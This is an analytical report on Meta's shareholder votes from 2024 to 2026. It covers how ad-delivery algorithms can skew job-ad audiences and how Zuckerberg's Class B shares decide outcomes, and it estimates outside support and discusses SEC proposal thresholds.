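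Suppose a haulage company advertises driving jobs to men and women equally and offers $2 per click. The software predicts from past behaviour that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth 6 cents if the viewer is a man and 4 cents if the viewer is a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 5 cents, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real auctions are less uniform, but a small difference in predicted interest can still produce a large difference in who sees the ad. This can happen even without data on users' sex, because the software can base its predictions on interests that tend to differ between men and women.

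Most of the safeguards in the board's reply would not prevent this. Meta required all advertisers to certify that they would not discriminate. It also limited how they could target ads for housing, jobs and credit in the United States, Canada and the EU. These rules govern the advertiser's choices, and the haulage company has done nothing wrong. Users can click "Why am I seeing this ad", but that doesn't help a woman who never saw the ad.

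### The company-wide risk assessment

The board's main answer was that Meta had already carried out a company-wide human rights risk assessment in 2022 and 2023. Meta's own human rights team led the assessment, considered all internationally recognised human rights, and identified the eight areas where Meta's potential harm to people was most significant, including freedom of expression, privacy, and the best interests of the child. The board wrote that the assessment included targeted advertising under "Privacy" and identified several ways such advertising might cause harm.

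A company-wide ranking of risks is a poor substitute for what the proponents requested. It helps Meta decide which risks to examine more closely, but someone has to examine the ad system's data to find out whether the system shows fewer job ads to women. The assessment also covered "inherent" risks, which normally means risks before a company takes any steps to reduce them, so it would not have shown whether Meta's safeguards worked.

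The board's choice of category is also a problem. It placed targeted advertising under "Privacy", although "Equality and Non-discrimination" was a separate category among the eight. Keeping everyone's data secure would not prevent a system from steering job ads towards men.

Meta's own human rights studies also weaken the board's argument. In the same reply, the board mentioned studies of individual countries, including Myanmar, India and the Philippines, so Meta evidently saw some value in narrower studies. The board didn't argue that a study of Meta's entire advertising system would be too broad or too expensive, though that would have been a reasonable argument.

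### The variance reduction system

The board did describe one measure that deals with delivery, Meta's "variance reduction system," which is meant to make the audience that sees an ad more like the audience that was eligible to see it.

In the haulage example, the eligible audience is half men and half women. Once enough people have seen the ad, the system estimates the mix of men and women among them. If 70% are men, more than their share of the eligible audience, it adjusts the ad's chances in later auctions so that more women see it. It keeps measuring and correcting while the ad runs. Meta does not ask users to state their race, so the system relies on statistical estimates of it.

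The board presented this as one of Meta's "new, ambitious efforts" and did not mention that it came from a legal settlement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing ads and settled the same day. The settlement required Meta to develop a system to reduce disparities in how it delivered those ads, and an independent reviewer would check its compliance. Meta deserves some credit for deciding to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. But Meta developed the system under legal pressure, so the system is weak evidence that the company would have fixed the problem on its own.

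The system also takes the eligible audience as its standard, so if an advertiser's choices have already left out most older people or most residents of a Black neighbourhood, it will reproduce that imbalance. Meta's targeting restrictions for housing, job and credit ads are supposed to prevent such exclusions. The system does not apply to ads for university courses or medical services, which the assessment in Proposal 10 would also have covered.

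## The votes and how Zuckerberg's shares decided them

On 1 April 2024, Zuckerberg controlled 344,515,496 Class B shares and 958,000 Class A shares. Together they carried 61.0% of the votes, so a proposal he opposed could get at most 39%.

In practice the maximum was lower, because many Class A holders don't vote. Those who did cast about 1.57 billion votes on each shareholder proposal in 2024, while Class B holders had 3.45 billion at the meeting. A proposal with all of those Class A votes and no Class B votes would have received about 31%. Proposal 5, which asked for one vote per share, got 26.3%, most of that maximum.

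### How outside shareholders voted

Meta doesn't publish results by share class, so outside shareholders' support can only be estimated. For Proposal 6, on generative AI misinformation, Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024), the filing that reports the results to the SEC, gives 838,763,123 votes for and 4,175,425,461 against, or 16.7% in favour. The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,448,102,660 votes. If all of those went against the proposal, as the board recommended, Class A holders cast the other 727,322,801 votes against it, and Class A support was 53.6%.

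(The filing calls the 3,448,102,660 "shares", but Meta had only about 345 million Class B shares. The figure counts votes, at ten per share.)

The estimate assumes that every Class B vote followed the board's recommendation, which is very likely. Even Proposal 5, the least opposed of the ten, had 3.70 billion votes against it. The Class A shares at the meeting carried 1.78 billion votes, so at least 1.9 billion of the votes against must have come from Class B. Zuckerberg controlled all but about 3 million of the Class B votes present, and he had no obvious reason to split his votes. If the other Class B holders all voted against the board's recommendation, the estimate for Proposal 6 would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

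Open MIC published the same 53.6% in the week after the meeting. Its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) later put the figure at 56.3%, saying the count excluded the founder's shares and those of "a small group of corporate insiders". The filing supports 53.6%, because reaching 56.3% would mean removing another 76 million votes against the proposal, and Meta's directors and executive officers together held only about 3 million Class A shares.

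The same method gives these results for all ten proposals:

| No. | Subject | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Official result | Class A estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One vote for every share | 1,319.2 | 3,700.6 | 26.3% | 83.9% |
| 6 | Generative AI misinformation | 838.8 | 4,175.4 | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| 7 | Voting results by share class | 859.7 | 4,160.4 | 17.1% | 54.7% |
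| 8 | Human rights risks outside the US | 274.7 | 4,738.8 | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| 9 | Board agenda | 888.1 | 4,132.3 | 17.7% | 56.5% |
| 10 | AI behind targeted advertising | 724.3 | 4,288.3 | 14.5% | 46.3% |
| 11 | Child safety targets | 925.7 | 4,088.7 | 18.5% | 59.1% |
| 12 | Minimum age | 15.6 | 4,998.4 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 13 | Political advertising | 152.7 | 4,855.8 | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| 14 | Lobbying and climate goals | 413.6 | 4,600.3 | 8.2% | 26.4% |

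Five proposals received a majority of the Class A votes cast. The majority for Proposal 6 was narrow and represented only about 38% of all Class A shares, because holders of more than a quarter of those shares did not vote on it. Open MIC estimated that a similar proposal received 45.7% of the independent vote the following week at Alphabet, where the founders also hold shares with ten votes each.

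Outside shareholders distinguished between the proposals. Proposals 11 and 12 cited many of the same harms to children, yet Proposal 11 got 59% of the Class A vote and Proposal 12 got 1%. The conservative politics of Proposal 12's sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, may have put some investors off, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the same group won about a third of the Class A vote with an AI proposal in 2026. Investors probably liked the idea of measuring harm much more than that of turning away young users.

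### The items that management proposed

Zuckerberg's votes also carried proposals that most outside shareholders opposed. Proposal 4, the amendment to the employee share plan, passed with 72.1% of the vote, although 89.0% of the votes outside Class B were against it. Meta's board could ignore a vote on any of the ten shareholder proposals, but it had asked for approval of this amendment, so his shares changed the actual outcome.

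Outside shareholders did not reject everything from management. By the same estimate, about 52% of Class A votes supported limiting officers' legal liability.

Holders of Class A shares were harsher on Peggy Alford, who chaired the committee responsible for pay, nominations and governance. They withheld 58.7% of their votes from her, although her official result was 81.6% in favour. Zuckerberg's shares greatly raised that figure, but she would have kept her seat without them because Meta elects directors by plurality. With ten nominees for ten seats, any nominee with at least one vote wins.

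### One vote for every share

Proposal 5 had the strongest outside support of the ten. NorthStar's pension plan and the New York State Common Retirement Fund asked the board to take all practicable steps towards one vote per share, preferably within seven years. They attributed a series of scandals to a lack of accountability, and quoted the whistleblower Frances Haugen, who told the US Senate that nobody was holding Zuckerberg accountable "but himself".

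The board made a serious argument in reply, that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. In 2023, Meta spent about $17.6 billion, 20% of its costs and expenses, on Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. Shareholders with equal votes might well have cut that spending, for better or worse. Even SHARE, the Canadian investor group behind Proposal 9, concedes that founder control can protect a company from short-term pressure and leave room for research that takes years to pay off.

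Meta's board also cited "various studies" that found that companies with several share classes perform no worse, but it didn't name any. Meta's own returns support this only modestly. They averaged 23.4% a year in the five years to the end of 2024, compared with 14.5% for the S&P 500 index and 22.9% for similar companies, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), a voting guide for investors. One company's record can't settle the question, since nobody knows how Meta would have done under equal voting.

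The board's other argument was that independent directors protect outside shareholders, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace those directors. Meta counted nine of its ten nominees in 2024 as independent, while Glass Lewis, which applies stricter tests, put the independent share of the board at 60%.

Zuckerberg also has enough votes to block any change to Meta's charter. The board could not have introduced equal voting without his support, but it could have drawn up a plan and tried to persuade him.

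### Results by class and the board's agenda

Proposal 7 asked Meta to report future voting results separately for each class of shares. Illinois's treasurer and the asset managers Schroders and Wespath filed it. The board called this unnecessary because Meta already disclosed who owned its shares, and said other companies with several share classes don't usually report votes this way.

Anyone can make a good estimate by subtracting insider votes, so the board had a point, but people who tried it got different answers. Glass Lewis put outside support for Proposal 5 at 68.7%, about 15 points below the Class A estimate. That figure implies Glass Lewis removed only about 3.1 billion insider votes, when Zuckerberg alone had 3.45 billion. Elsewhere in the same document, it gave 74.8%. Meta already reports attendance by class, so it could probably end this confusion with little effort by reporting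 votes that way too.

Proposal 9 was more modest. Zuckerberg, as chair of Meta's board, set its agenda together with the lead independent director, then Robert Kimmitt. SHARE, acting for the United Church of Canada's pension fund, wanted each of them to be able to add items without the other's consent. It argued that Zuckerberg could otherwise keep the board from discussing a topic.

The board answered that Kimmitt could already call special meetings of the board and separate meetings of the independent directors. That is a good answer to the claim that Zuckerberg could block a discussion entirely. But if the lead director can already call a meeting, it is hard to see the harm in letting him add an item to the agenda, and the board didn't identify any. SHARE acknowledged that the existing arrangement reportedly worked well, but wanted the rule in place before a conflict arose. It put outside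 support at "almost 60%", slightly above the 56.5% the filing implies.

### Proxy advisers and large investors

Many institutions follow, or at least consult, proxy advisers, which are firms that recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two best known, recommended voting for Proposal 6, according to Open MIC. That probably helped, but it's impossible to tell from the result how many investors would have backed the proposal anyway. Glass Lewis, the other well-known adviser, recommended voting against Alford's election that year.

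Open MIC also named Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and the Californian pension fund CalSTRS as supporters of the earlier proposal at Microsoft. Their votes there don't establish how they voted at Meta.

The largest outside holders were Vanguard with 186 million Class A shares, BlackRock with 158 million and Fidelity's parent company, FMR, with 134 million. The three firms can't all have voted their full holdings against Proposal 5, because only 253 million Class A votes went against it. Proposal 12 received only 15.6 million votes, so none of the three can have voted more than a small part of its holding for it.

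Proposal 6 won the Class A vote by 111 million votes. It would have lost if holders of 56 million shares had switched sides, and each of these three firms had more than twice that many, so one large fund manager could have reversed the result. The "majority of independent shareholders" in Open MIC's press release was a majority of shares rather than of shareholders.

### The 2025 and 2026 meetings

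The generative AI misinformation proposal did not return in 2025 or 2026, but others did, some with new wording. The estimates below use the totals in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), with the official result in brackets.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 83.9% (26.3%) | 82.5% (25.8%) | 85.4% (26.5%) |
| Voting results by share class | 54.7% (17.1%) | 65.9% (20.6%) | 64.9% (20.1%) |
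| Child safety report | 59.1% (18.5%) | 43.0% (13.4%) | – |
| Child safety in executive pay | – | – | 11.1% (3.4%) |
| Human rights and targeted advertising | 46.3% (14.5%) | – | – |
| Data collection and advertising | – | 34.9% (10.9%) | – |
| Oversight of data used for AI | – | 31.9% (9.9%) | 33.0% (10.2%) |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | – | – | 21.4% (6.6%) |

Support for equal voting rights held steady, and support for publishing results by share class rose. Support for the proposals on AI and safety fell. The child safety proposal had the same title in 2024 and 2025, but its support among Class A shares fell by 16 percentage points, and it no longer had a majority of Class A votes.

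Glass Lewis recommended a vote for it in 2025, along with six of the other eight shareholder proposals. Only the two proposals on voting rights won a majority of Class A votes. A proposal for a report on deepfakes in child exploitation got about 21% despite the firm's support.

Glass Lewis also advised shareholders to withhold their votes from Tony Xu, Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston and Alford. All four sat on the governance committee, and Glass Lewis held them responsible for not acting on the 2024 vote for equal voting rights. It did not think it appropriate to oppose Zuckerberg, although he was the person who could grant equal voting rights. All four kept their seats. Class A holders withheld about 31% of their votes from Xu, down from 41% the year before.

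Two other results in 2025 followed the pattern of 2024. Shareholders approved a new employee share plan, though about 79% of Class A votes opposed it. Glass Lewis had objected that the plan would automatically add new shares and could dilute existing holders by up to 20%. Meta also asked shareholders how often to hold an advisory vote on executive pay. About 93% of Class A votes favoured every year, but Zuckerberg's shares secured the board's choice of every three years. When the investor John Chevedden proposed annual votes in 2026, his proposal received 27.1% in the official count and about 87.5% of Class A votes.

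In 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center submitted a proposal asking Meta to report on the risks of training AI on data obtained illegally or unethically. Mercy Investment Services, which had led the 2024 proposal on targeted advertising, joined others that year in requesting an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise ads. They argued that these conversations are highly revealing and that users could not fully opt out, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). The board answered both proposals by pointing to its existing privacy reviews and disclosures.

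Proxy Impact, which had filed the 2024 child safety proposal, asked for a study of whether to tie senior executives' pay to child safety. The proposal won only 11.1% of the Class A vote, even though the vote came two months after the New Mexico jury's verdict. Some investors may have accepted the board's argument that pay is a matter for its independent committee. The idea also had a practical weakness, because Zuckerberg has taken a salary of $1 and no bonus, so a link to bonuses would not have affected the person with the most power over the company.

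Corpgov's independent calculation, in *Meta AGM Results*, gives almost the same figures for 2026. It excludes only Zuckerberg's own votes and puts support at 85.2% for equal voting and 21.3% for the chatbot proposal.

### The resubmission thresholds

To be resubmitted, a proposal must have won 5%, 15% or 25% of all votes cast, including Zuckerberg's, depending on how often shareholders have recently voted on the subject. About 5.01 billion votes were cast on Proposal 6, so 15% was about 752 million. Since the Class B votes were all against, reaching that number would have taken 48% of the 1.57 billion Class A votes. By the same arithmetic, a 5% threshold at Meta requires about 16% of the Class A vote, and a 25% threshold requires about 80%.

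A proposal at Meta can therefore win a clear majority of outside shareholders' votes three years in a row and still be open to exclusion. The request for results by share class is now in that position, because about 65% of Class A votes supported it in 2026 but the official figure was 20.1%. The equal voting proposal has stayed above the 25% threshold, though by only about 40 million votes in 2025.

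The generative AI proposal returned after getting 16.7%, far more than a first proposal needs. The thresholds may have kept others off later ballots. Proposals 12 and 13 fell below 5% in 2024 and did not reappear in the next two years, although the ballots don't show whether their sponsors tried again. Shareholders had already voted on a human rights assessment of targeted advertising in 2022 and 2023, so Proposal 10 needed 25% in 2024 and got 14.5%. The child safety report had been on the ballot in 2023 and 2024, so it also needed 25% in 2025 and got 13.4%. That may be why Proxy Impact turned to executive pay.

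The rule may not last much longer. In November 2025, SEC staff stopped answering most companies' requests to exclude proposals, and in August 2026 they stopped answering all of them, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they can leave a proposal out, and they risk a lawsuit if they are wrong.

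On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should decide which proposals go to shareholders. The change would remove both the thresholds and the federal right to have a proposal printed. It could give Zuckerberg even more control at Meta, because he holds a majority of the votes by himself and Glass Lewis lists no supermajority requirement for amending the bylaws.

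The SEC had not adopted the change by 1 December, when McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for investors who were asking Congress to oppose it.
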